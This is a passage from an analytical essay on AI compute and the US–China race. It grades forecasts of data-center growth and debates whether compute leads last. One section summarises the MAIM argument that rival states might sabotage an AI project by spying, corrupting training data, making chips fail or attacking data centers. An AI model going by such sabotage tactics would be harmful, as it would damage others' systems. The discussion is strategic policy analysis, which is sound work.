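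2. A given level of ability gets cheaper, by perhaps a factor of four a year, but companies spend the savings on smarter models, so their costs keep rising.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. Several US companies will have enough chips by then. China can't make enough good ones, so it will have them only if it can get American ones.
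5. If China gets them, both countries will have this kind of AI, and China may pull ahead by directing more of its talent and money to military uses. If it doesn't, the United States and its allies will have the AI to themselves for a while. They could use it to build even better AI and make the lead last.

DeepSeek's low costs fit the second step. A model as good as the previous year's American models should cost about a quarter as much. Amodei thought DeepSeek's model was behind those by about a factor of two in compute, so a cost one-eighth as high would have been normal.

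DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. It probably got some of them when they were legal to export, and others had probably been smuggled. Amodei thought China could hide $1 billion in chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he counted one Chinese company among those able to make near-frontier models, and said its future depended on getting many more chips.

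Judging by Amodei's own numbers, the lead would last for years but not forever. Suppose the first AI of this kind takes a million chips and a Chinese developer can get only 50,000. If the compute needed falls fourfold a year, the developer can match that AI in a little over two years. But Amodei's factor of four includes better hardware, which China might not have. His team's 2020 estimate for better methods alone was 1.68 times a year, and at that rate catching up would take almost six years. The lead would be permanent only if American AI sped up its own development enough during that time to stay out of reach.

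Amodei still held this view a year later. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years, and that the clusters available around 2027 would be able to run millions of copies of it. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he compared selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

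### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

*2028*, published in May 2026 by Amodei's company, Anthropic, describes two possible futures. If the United States tightens its controls, American models will be 12–24 months ahead in 2028, and China won't match them until 2029 or 2030. If it doesn't, Chinese models will be only a few months behind, and China may put them to use faster.

Anthropic accepts that China has plenty of cheap energy but thinks it has too few chips to use it. China can't get the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips, or make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a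 year, an elevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about 21 months, which is within Anthropic's range.

Aschenbrenner treated better methods as a separate advantage that China could steal. Anthropic thinks better methods come largely from having more compute for research, so a lead in chips should also produce a growing lead in methods.

But in May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were only "at least several months" ahead. It attributes this to talented Chinese researchers and three workarounds:

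- **Smuggling.** US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.
- **Renting chips abroad.** Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asia, on chips that nobody may sell to China. US law restricts the sale of these chips but not their use from a distance.
- **Distillation.** Chinese labs use thousands of fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models.

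These workarounds may well explain the small gap, but they also make the theory hard to test, because its supporters can credit the controls if Chinese developers fall behind and blame the loopholes if they keep up. A fair test has to count all the compute that Chinese developers use, wherever the chips are. Anthropic has a commercial interest, since it competes with these developers and wants the law to make clear that distilling its models in this way is illegal.

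Anthropic makes a weaker claim than that the country with the most compute wins. It thinks "race" is a misleading word because there is no finish line. It also thinks a country with slightly worse AI could come out ahead by adopting it faster.

### Would China let the United States win?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a project like the one the Commission wanted would provoke an attack. Satellites would easily spot a huge AI complex in the desert, and many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would be in danger if the Americans lost control of a superintelligence and at their mercy if they kept control, so it would have a strong reason to wreck the project before it was finished.

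"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. China could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data center. An underground data center would take three to five times as long to build, could push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

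Hendrycks and colleagues accept that compute matters. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its benchmark scores, and they want strict controls to keep chips away from terrorists and rogue states. But they object that a country whose lead threatened its rivals might never get to use it.

The same objection applies to the lead that Anthropic wants, even though Anthropic doesn't propose a single national project. Hendrycks and colleagues think no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI, whereas Anthropic expects that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

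Aschenbrenner foresaw the danger of sabotage and wanted the government to guard the data centers. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on China's own AI. This timing is a problem because China would also know that it was its last chance to attack. Harris and Harris agree that sabotage is likely, but conclude that the United States should build securely from the start and disrupt its rivals' projects.

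*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the standoff would last. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would remain, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable. This is a problem for MAIM, but it doesn't make a national project any safer.

MAIM is most convincing when there is one obvious target. If several companies have clusters at many sites that also serve ordinary customers, China would have trouble telling which sites to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections partly for this reason.

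### What each version predicts for 2025 to 2028

| Forecast | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The US government takes charge of AGI development (Aschenbrenner) | By the end of 2028, the leading labs work together on a project that the government directs and Congress helps fund | The labs remain rivals, and the government only regulates them and buys from them |
| China can outbuild the United States (Aschenbrenner) | Once China's leaders make AGI a priority, its clusters grow as fast as American ones or faster | China has spare power, but a lack of chips keeps its clusters much smaller |
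| The United States has no real lead until it secures its labs (Harris and Harris) | China quickly gets hold of American advances | The gap widens although the labs' security remains poor |
| Millions of chips will be necessary for AI smarter than almost all humans (Amodei) | Several US companies have such AI in 2026 or 2027, and China has it only if it gets millions of chips | No one has it by the end of 2027, or a Chinese developer builds it with far fewer chips |
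| Tighter controls preserve the lead (Anthropic) | American models are 12–24 months ahead in 2028 if the controls tighten, and a few months ahead if they don't | The gap stays small after China loses access to chips and American models, or grows while it still has access |
| An open bid for superintelligence provokes sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | China attacks or credibly threatens a US project, starting with covert methods | The United States openly pursues a decisive lead, and China makes no serious attempt to stop it |

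The Commission and SCSP made proposals rather than forecasts, so Congress could ignore the proposals without proving them wrong. Covert sabotage is also hard to rule out, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and a sabotaged run could look the same.

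## Two rival views: efficiency cancels a compute lead, or rivals tie because their compute is similar

People who expect a close race between AI developers disagree about the reason. Some think the advantage from a compute lead doesn't last, because costs fall and followers copy the leader's methods. Others think compute matters a great deal, and that the leaders are level because they can each get about the same amount of it. The disagreement matters most if one developer ever gets ten times its rivals' compute, because the first group would expect the rivals to catch up soon and the second would expect them to fall behind.

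### From the "no moat" memo to the critics of scaling

A leaked Google document made the efficiency view widely known. According to Fortune (2023), the senior engineer Luke Sernau published it inside the company in early April 2023. A month later, Patel and Ahmad (2023) released it through the research firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that they disagreed with it. In business, a moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors.

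Sernau based his case on what happened after someone leaked LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in March 2023. Within weeks, volunteers had turned it into a range of chatbots. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of adjustments to a model instead of retraining all its parameters. Each set cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, and people could add new sets on top of old ones. Sernau wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He didn't think secrecy would help, since Google's researchers regularly left for other companies and took what they knew with them.

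The $100 didn't include the cost of LLaMA, which Meta had paid for. Vicuna, one of Sernau's main examples, was also trained on conversations people had with ChatGPT. Building on the leaders' expensive work got these developers close to the leaders, but it is a poor way to overtake them.

Sara Hooker, a former vice president of research at the AI company Cohere, made a more theoretical case. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (Hooker, 2025), she stressed that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's loss, and credited much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as distillation and step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* describes how she found the same pattern in two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open-weight models. *Hype, Sustainability,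 and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) had also disputed the assumption that better performance comes mainly from scale.

Hooker's examples are good evidence that parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. They are weaker evidence about compute, which also depends on the amount of training text. They also tend to compare newer small models with older large ones, and someone who thinks compute is decisive would still expect methods to improve over time.

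Hooker has since raised money to act on her view. Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, reports that her startup, Adaption Labs, wants to build models that keep learning without expensive retraining. She told him that most labs wouldn't quadruple the size of their models each year, because the current design was reaching saturation. But she also said that compute helps more when a model is answering questions than during its initial training. If so, giant training clusters matter less, though having more chips could still help a developer.

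### Why a fixed capability doesn't stay exclusive

The efficiency view is most convincing about capabilities that already exist. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect: as chips and methods improve, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. Suppose the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year and a leader can spend $R$ times as much as a follower. If the follower's budget stays the same, it can match what the leader has today after

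$$\text{delay in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

At Amodei's rough estimate of a fourfold fall each year, a tenfold lead lasts about 20 months and a hundredfold lead about 40. The leader must multiply its spending by ten to add another 20 months. If AGI is a fixed level of capability, a big cluster might get a developer there first, but others would reach it soon after.

But the leader also benefits from the better chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues call this the performance effect and conclude that the biggest spenders will keep discovering new capabilities first.

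A compute lead stops mattering only if followers gain more from efficiency than leaders do, or if performance approaches a ceiling. As an example of a ceiling, Pilz and colleagues cite software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth little. Sernau hoped for both. He thought small models would improve faster because people could revise them faster, and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

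### Why similar compute would produce a tie

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might close the gap, and asks whether each helps small developers more than large ones.

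Small developers have a reason to invent more efficient methods, and they can take more risks because a failed run costs them less. But testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. The richest developers also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Epoch AI points out that Google and OpenAI developed the transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models.

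Rivals can copy a leader's methods. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A copier still has to work out the details and then complete its own training run, which might take three months while the leader moves on. Large developers can also copy small ones, more easily if the small ones publish their models.

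Epoch AI thinks distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, helps small developers most, perhaps cutting the compute they need several-fold. It works less well when the copy is much smaller than the original. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of hard science questions, but the smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 33.8%. Leading developers can also withhold their best models, and developers that use distillation still need to do a lot of their own trial-and-error training to get a model that reasons well.

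Epoch AI concludes that these methods together probably don't make up for having a tenth of the compute, but it calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough. It also offers a "weak" guess that the capability gap between American and Chinese models has stayed about the same because the gap in overall compute has too.

The same reasoning explains why the leaders would be close to each other. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chip fleet was only about one and a half times the size of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, as it does at Aschenbrenner's rates, this advantage would amount to about two months, assuming both companies used the same share of their chips for training.

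The leading AI companies have stayed close to each other partly because they can rent compute. Epoch AI reports that in April 2026 alone, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and added the cloud company CoreWeave as a supplier. Its deal to rent Colossus 1 from xAI also covers part of Colossus 2 and costs up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, but Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic's spending would match OpenAI's in a little over three years.

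Investors have seen the race both ways. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, recalled that five "finalists" had once seemed to be pulling away from everyone else: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All had models as good as GPT-4 and enough capital to keep scaling. A year later, new companies such as Thinking Machines were claiming talent, not cluster size, as their main advantage.

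### What the economists measured

The most detailed statistical case for the importance of compute comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation of this form:

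$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + 0.79\log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

Here $y$ is the score after a correction for guessing, and $C$ is training compute. The next two terms capture how much models across the field improved over time and how efficient each developer is. The last term captures what is specific to one model. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

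Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, and they expect developers without access to large amounts of it to fall behind there. Below the frontier, some developers can reach a given score with far less compute than others, and one company's models can differ in efficiency by a factor of 40. On this evidence, efficiency can cancel a compute lead for cheap, fairly capable models, but not for the best ones.

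One reason for caution is that the dataset relies on outside guesses for some closed models. It implies that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. Mertens and colleagues got similar results without the guesses, but that meant dropping several of the most important models. Another reason is that they left out reasoning models. When they added these back, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale.

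The headline result also concerns why the best models improved between 2022 and 2025, which is a different question from why several developers are level today. The developer effects come closer to answering the second question. Converted into compute, they imply that Google is about 6 times as efficient as a typical small developer, Anthropic 9 times, OpenAI 10 times and xAI 13 times. These similar figures fit the idea that the leaders have much the same methods and that compute makes the difference. But for all of them except Google, the standard error is nearly as large as the estimate, so the real differences could be much bigger.

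### Where the two views part

The two explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at the leaders alone. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies hiring from the same small pool of researchers and relying on the same cloud providers. The researchers carry methods from one company to another, as the efficiency view requires, while the cloud providers give rivals access to similar hardware. The two views lead to clearly different predictions only when developers have very different amounts of compute.

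| Situation | Efficiency view | Similar-compute view |
|---|---|---|
| A developer has a tenth of the leaders' compute | It stays within months of them, and a better method could put it ahead | It stays roughly a year or more behind at the frontier, or somewhat less if it can distill the leaders' models |
| A developer doubles its compute and its rivals don't | Little changes, and better data or methods would have helped more | It gains about four months, which could put it ahead of rivals that were level with it |
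| One developer gains a tenfold lead over all the others | The others catch up within months as its methods spread | It pulls away, and stays ahead until others get comparable compute |

The times in the last column come from Aschenbrenner's rates, at which a tenfold lead in compute equals a lead of one year. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives one to two years for the same lead, or half to one generation of models.

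Doubling compute is a poor test because both views predict a fairly small change. By the equation of Mertens and colleagues, it would raise a score of 50% only to about 56%, and a good new training method could easily hide the difference. A tenfold lead over every serious rival would be much more informative, but the leaders' fleets have not differed by nearly that much. Some developers do have a tenth of the leaders' compute, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put open-weight models only four months behind closed ones in May 2026. This seems to favor the efficiency view, unless distillation explains why the gap is so small.

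### The reply that the decisive scale lies ahead

People who expected the largest cluster to win can accept that the race is close and argue that nobody has built the decisive cluster yet. Aschenbrenner thought AGI would probably take a cluster costing about $100 billion, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Stargate Abilene at $31 billion. Perhaps several companies could afford a site like Abilene, but only one or two could afford a cluster three times as expensive.

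The developers also hadn't put all their compute into larger training runs. The AI publication Transformer reports that in 2025 they didn't have enough compute in one location for the next tenfold increase in initial training. They also needed chips for experiments and customers. OpenAI could have waited another year for a much larger GPT-5, but under pressure from competitors it instead released a reasoning model with less initial training. On this account, the close results of 2025 are weak evidence of what a much larger run would do.

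A second argument, already central to AI 2027, is that compute will become more valuable once AI systems do much of the research. Epoch AI attributes today's close race to similar compute, but accepts that this could happen. In April 2026 it thought the gains from AI research assistants were perhaps noticeable but not large, and that this would probably change within a few years. Astral Codex Ten adds that a lead of a year or two would matter far more if one country's models had reached superintelligence while the other's were still approaching it.

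Compute may also become more concentrated. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, grow a third faster than the total each year, and have about 80% within five years. Smaller developers would find it very hard to compete, but two companies would remain at the top, so this doesn't explain why one of them would win.

The reply is reasonable, because a tie between $30 billion clusters doesn't prove that one $100 billion cluster would tie with several smaller ones. But it needs a size and a date, or its supporters could say after every tie that the next cluster will be decisive. Aschenbrenner gave both, predicting a $100 billion cluster between 2026 and 2028. If rivals with a tenth of the compute match a model trained on such a cluster within months, the reply will look much weaker, though he could still point to the trillion-dollar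 cluster he thought superintelligence might need. If three companies build $100 billion clusters at about the same time, the similar-compute view predicts another tie.

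## Were the clusters built on the forecast schedule?

The largest AI sites grew about as fast as Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted, at least until the end of 2026. His forecast for that year, in *Situational Awareness*, was a cluster of about a million H100-equivalents that used a gigawatt of power and cost tens of billions of dollars. Three American sites are now roughly that big. His forecast of a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028 looks much less accurate. No site under construction will come close to that size, and companies are running out of time to start one.

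The table lists the main forecasts and their grades. As before, a cluster under a third of the forecast size counts as a miss. Epoch AI estimated the site sizes, and the investment and revenue figures come from company plans and unaudited reports.

| Forecast | Observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: the largest cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents | Colossus 1 had 100,000 in September 2024 | Met |
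| 2026: 1 million H100-equivalents | Colossus 2 has about 1.48 million | Met |
| 2026: 1 GW | Colossus 2 has 1.25 GW of IT power and New Carlisle 1.04 GW | Met |
| 2026: tens of billions of dollars | $31–47 billion for each of the three largest sites | Met |
| 2027: companies aim to build $100 billion clusters (Amodei) | The largest site under construction will cost about $86 billion, in 2028 | Close, but late |
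| 2028: 10 million H100-equivalents and 10 GW | The largest plans are 3.7 million at one site and 2.26 GW at another | Probably a miss |
| 2028: hundreds of billions of dollars | About $86 billion | Probably a miss |
| 2030: 100 million H100-equivalents and 100 GW | Power is on course for 33–37 GW | Too early to grade, but behind on power |
| World AI investment of $500 billion in 2026 | Four companies planned to spend $725 billion, not all of it on AI | Met |
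| AI uses as much power in 2026 as 5% of US generation | Probably 6–7%, but possibly as little as 3% or as much as 11% | Roughly met |
| The world has about 22 million H100-equivalents in March 2026 (implied by Dean) | About 20 million | Nearly met |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | The highest figure reported for one company that summer was a little over $65 billion | Missed, by less than a factor of two |
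| Power limits growth more than chips do | Long waits for turbines, but also delays with other causes | Partly right |

### The largest sites in 2026

Epoch AI's pages differ on which site is the largest because it keeps revising its estimates. Its ranking updated on November 6, 2026, put New Carlisle first. In its newest figures, from late November, Epoch AI raised Colossus 2 from 946 to 1,246 megawatts of IT power and left New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene unchanged, which makes Colossus 2 the largest site by both power and computing capacity.

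| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Chips | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | about 580,000 Nvidia B200s and B300s | about $47 billion |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | about 1.3 million Amazon Trainium2s | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 302,400 Nvidia B300s and about 100,000 others | $31.2 billion |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 MW | 770,000 | – | about $26 billion |
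| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 | – | about $24 billion |

The figures marked "about" are calculations from Epoch AI's other estimates. For example, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* cites a stock-market filing in which the owner listed about 110,000 GB200s, 110,000 GB300s and at least 220,000 more GB300s. Those 440,000 chips made up the 1.11 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted in June, and the same ratio gives about 580,000 chips now. The whole New Carlisle site would have about 1.3 million chips at the rate for its first half-million, which comes from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The costs marked "about" assume $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

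Other sources can give very different capital costs. Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) called New Carlisle an $11 billion project. In Epoch AI's model, the land, buildings and utility works for a site of this size cost about $12 billion, so the $11 billion figure probably leaves out most of the chips.

Aschenbrenner's trend can also be checked between the milestone years. With 10,000 H100-equivalents in August 2022 and tenfold growth every two years, his forecast for a date $t$, in years, is

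$$N(t) = 10{,}000 \times 10^{(t-2022.6)/2}$$

The table compares this with the record sites in Epoch AI's data.

| Date | Largest site | Estimated H100-equivalents | Aschenbrenner's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 280,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 490,000 |
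| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 650,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 | 850,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,400,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that the record has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024. That is close to the 3.2 in Aschenbrenner's trend, which came from what he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The match is partly luck, since plausible errors in the data could put the true growth rate anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. The conclusion for 2026 is more certain. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of record sites' computing capacity are within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if Colossus 2 is smaller than estimated by that factor, it has 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

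His power forecast was slightly more accurate than it looks when only IT equipment is counted, because his one gigawatt was for the whole site, including cooling. By that measure, Colossus 2 may need as much as 1.7 gigawatts, and New Carlisle probably passed one gigawatt in March 2026.

He was too optimistic about prices. His assumptions implied that the price per H100-equivalent would fall from about $50,000 for GPT-4's cluster to about $15,000 by 2026. It is about $31,000 at Abilene, twice his figure, and about $48,000 at New Carlisle. At Abilene's price, a trillion dollars would buy 33 million H100-equivalents rather than the 100 million he forecast for 2030. But Epoch AI calculates these costs from power and a standard price, so the companies may have paid considerably more or less.

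### Do several linked sites count as one cluster?

Aschenbrenner forecast the size of training clusters, but Epoch AI measures sites, and operators don't always use a whole site as one cluster. A stricter count would include only chips that can work together as one cluster.

The research firm SemiAnalysis used a similar standard in 2025. Its report, which OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* reproduced in part, still ranked Colossus 1 as the largest working cluster, with about 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at around 280,000 H100-equivalents, the level Aschenbrenner's trend reached in June 2025. By the stricter standard, the largest cluster would therefore have been at most a few months behind the forecast. SemiAnalysis left Google out of the comparison because Google was so good at training across several data centers.

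Counting sites in different states as one cluster would put construction ahead of the forecast. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, described Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, as one data center spread over three states. In October 2025 the project had a million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. That was twice the size of New Carlisle at the time, and Aschenbrenner's trend didn't reach that level until early 2026.

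But Albergotti reported that Claude was running on those chips, and the chips don't all have to work on one calculation for that. A company can answer one customer's question in Indiana and another's in a different state. In a training run, all the chips have to keep exchanging their results. Linked sites should therefore count as one cluster if a developer trains a model across them. Epoch AI says this is uncommon and that developers have demonstrated it only below frontier scale.

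The distinction mattered little up to 2026 because the largest single sites kept up with the forecast by themselves, but it will matter much more in 2028.

### Why 10 gigawatts in 2028 looks out of reach

The largest site Epoch AI expects by 2028 is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of that year. That is less than a quarter of the 10 gigawatts Aschenbrenner forecast. The next largest are New Carlisle at 1,925 megawatts, Stargate New Mexico at 1,750, Meta's Hyperion at 1,632 and Colossus 2 at 1,531. All five sites linked into one cluster would have 9.1 gigawatts. Their owners are rivals, so only something like the government project Aschenbrenner predicted seems likely to bring them together.

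At Epoch AI's rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion and New Carlisle would cost $72.9 billion. The Fairwater figure is close to the $100 billion that Microsoft and OpenAI had reportedly planned to spend on a project for 2028, and OpenAI is one of the site's users. Spending on single sites is therefore approaching the level at which Aschenbrenner thought AGI was likely, but it is well short of the hundreds of billions in his table for 2028.

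Extrapolating from past growth gives a somewhat better result. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Starting from $P_0$ gigawatts, the record after $m$ months would be

$$P(m) = P_0 \times 2^{m/10}$$

New Carlisle had 1.04 gigawatts at the start of November 2026. On the current trend, the largest site would have about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and about 33 at the end of 2030. Starting from the newer figure for Colossus 2 gives about 7 and 37. Cooling and other overheads might raise the 37 to about 50 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner forecast 100, which the IT power of a single site would reach in the first half of 2032 on the same trend.

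Even 6 gigawatts would require a site almost three times as large as any that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has begun, so it could be missing one that starts soon. It found in November 2025 that companies can build gigawatt-scale sites in two years or less, so a huge site begun at the end of 2026 might just be ready in time. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, an online essay from 2026, puts the planned size of Hyperion at 7.5 gigawatts and of Stargate's site in the United Arab Emirates at 5. But Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have only about a fifth of its planned power by 2028.

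The outlook is better for computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per watt. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Hyperion to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, about three-quarters of what Aschenbrenner's trend gives for that month. It expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The largest sites would then return to the trend as Hyperion and QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, opened.

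That return now looks less likely. Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids in October from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The trend reaches 10 million in August 2028, and no known site is on course for half of that.

### What sped construction up and what slowed it down

Elon Musk's xAI built fastest, putting up Colossus 1 in 122 days. At Colossus 2, it cleared land next to an existing building in February 2025 and had about 110,000 chips running there by October. To get power quickly, it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI suggests it may have chosen this location to get faster approval. The Decoder reported in 2025 that the expansion could bring more than 1.1 gigawatts online by 2027, and Colossus 2 passed that level in 2026.

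Amazon took longer at New Carlisle but built on a similar scale. It began clearing land in February 2024, had seven buildings working by June 2025 and had 910 megawatts of IT power by March 2026. It cools the chips directly with air, without the large outdoor cooling equipment found at most other sites. This probably saved some time, since unfinished cooling equipment can delay the opening of a completed building.

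These dates are approximate because satellites can show when a roof is finished but not when the chips start running. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for installing the racks and network, and longer if it can see that the power or cooling isn't ready. It allowed four extra months for two of New Carlisle's newer buildings. In June 2026 it expected Meta's Prometheus to have a million H100-equivalents by October, but in late November the site had 770,000.

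Aschenbrenner thought electricity would be the main obstacle, and it has been hard to get. He expected large gas plants to take about two years to build, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports that the wait for large gas turbines reached six years and that manufacturers had sold everything they could make through 2027.

He was right that companies would turn to natural gas despite their climate pledges. Meta ordered ten gas plants for Hyperion, and Microsoft joined Chevron and the investment firm Engine No. 1 in a 5-gigawatt project in West Texas. He had warned against putting clusters in the Middle East, but the US government approved exports of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

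Sites had problems besides power. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, which Epoch AI took as a sign that the site would open later than planned. The cut to Cedar Rapids came from the choice of chips. Epoch AI now expects the site to have more chips than before, about 400,000, but half of them will be B300s instead of the newer Rubin chips.

The evidence that electricity is the tightest limit is therefore mixed. Scarce electricity affected where companies built and how much they spent on their own generators, but the largest sites still reached a gigawatt on time. Electricity may be a much harder limit at 10 gigawatts, because a company would need to find several times as many turbines at once.

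AI's total electricity use is roughly what Aschenbrenner expected. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, and contain perhaps 45% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the rest needs a similar amount of power per unit of computing, the world's AI data centers can draw about 45 gigawatts in total. Data centers typically average 60–80% of their power capacity, so AI would consume roughly 27–36 gigawatts, or about 6–7% of US electricity generation. Aschenbrenner's figure for 2026 was 5%. The estimate is very rough because Epoch AI's sites could contain from 30% to 78% of the world's AI computing capacity.

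### Investment ran ahead of the forecast and revenue fell behind

Aschenbrenner expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reported that the four companies planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment, up 77% on 2025. These are plans rather than audited results, and some of the money will go on things other than AI, such as warehouses. But the total leaves out Oracle, SpaceXAI and every company outside the United States, so world investment in AI for 2026 is probably at least as high as he forecast.

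US economic statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI calculates that data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment made up 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice their earlier share. That is a little under $500 billion a year in the United States alone. The forecast's next milestone is $1 trillion in 2027, which the four companies would reach if they raised their spending another 38%.

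It isn't clear how long they can keep doing this. In June 2026 Epoch AI calculated that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that they would have to use savings, borrow or find outside investors. In August Epoch AI looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing probably wouldn't be the first thing to stop frontier developers from getting more compute.

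The world's stock of AI chips grew almost as fast as Dean expected in the forecast behind AI 2027. His growth rate implies 22.5 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimates about 20.2 million were in operation by then. Another year at Dean's growth rate would add about 25 million, enough to meet Aschenbrenner's forecast that companies would ship tens of millions in 2026.

Revenue is harder to grade, because the fastest-growing AI companies haven't published full audited accounts. Most reports give a run rate, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. In spring 2026, OpenAI's run rate was reportedly a little over $25 billion and Anthropic's $19–20 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). In mid-August, The Business Times reported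 that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At the end of September, Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

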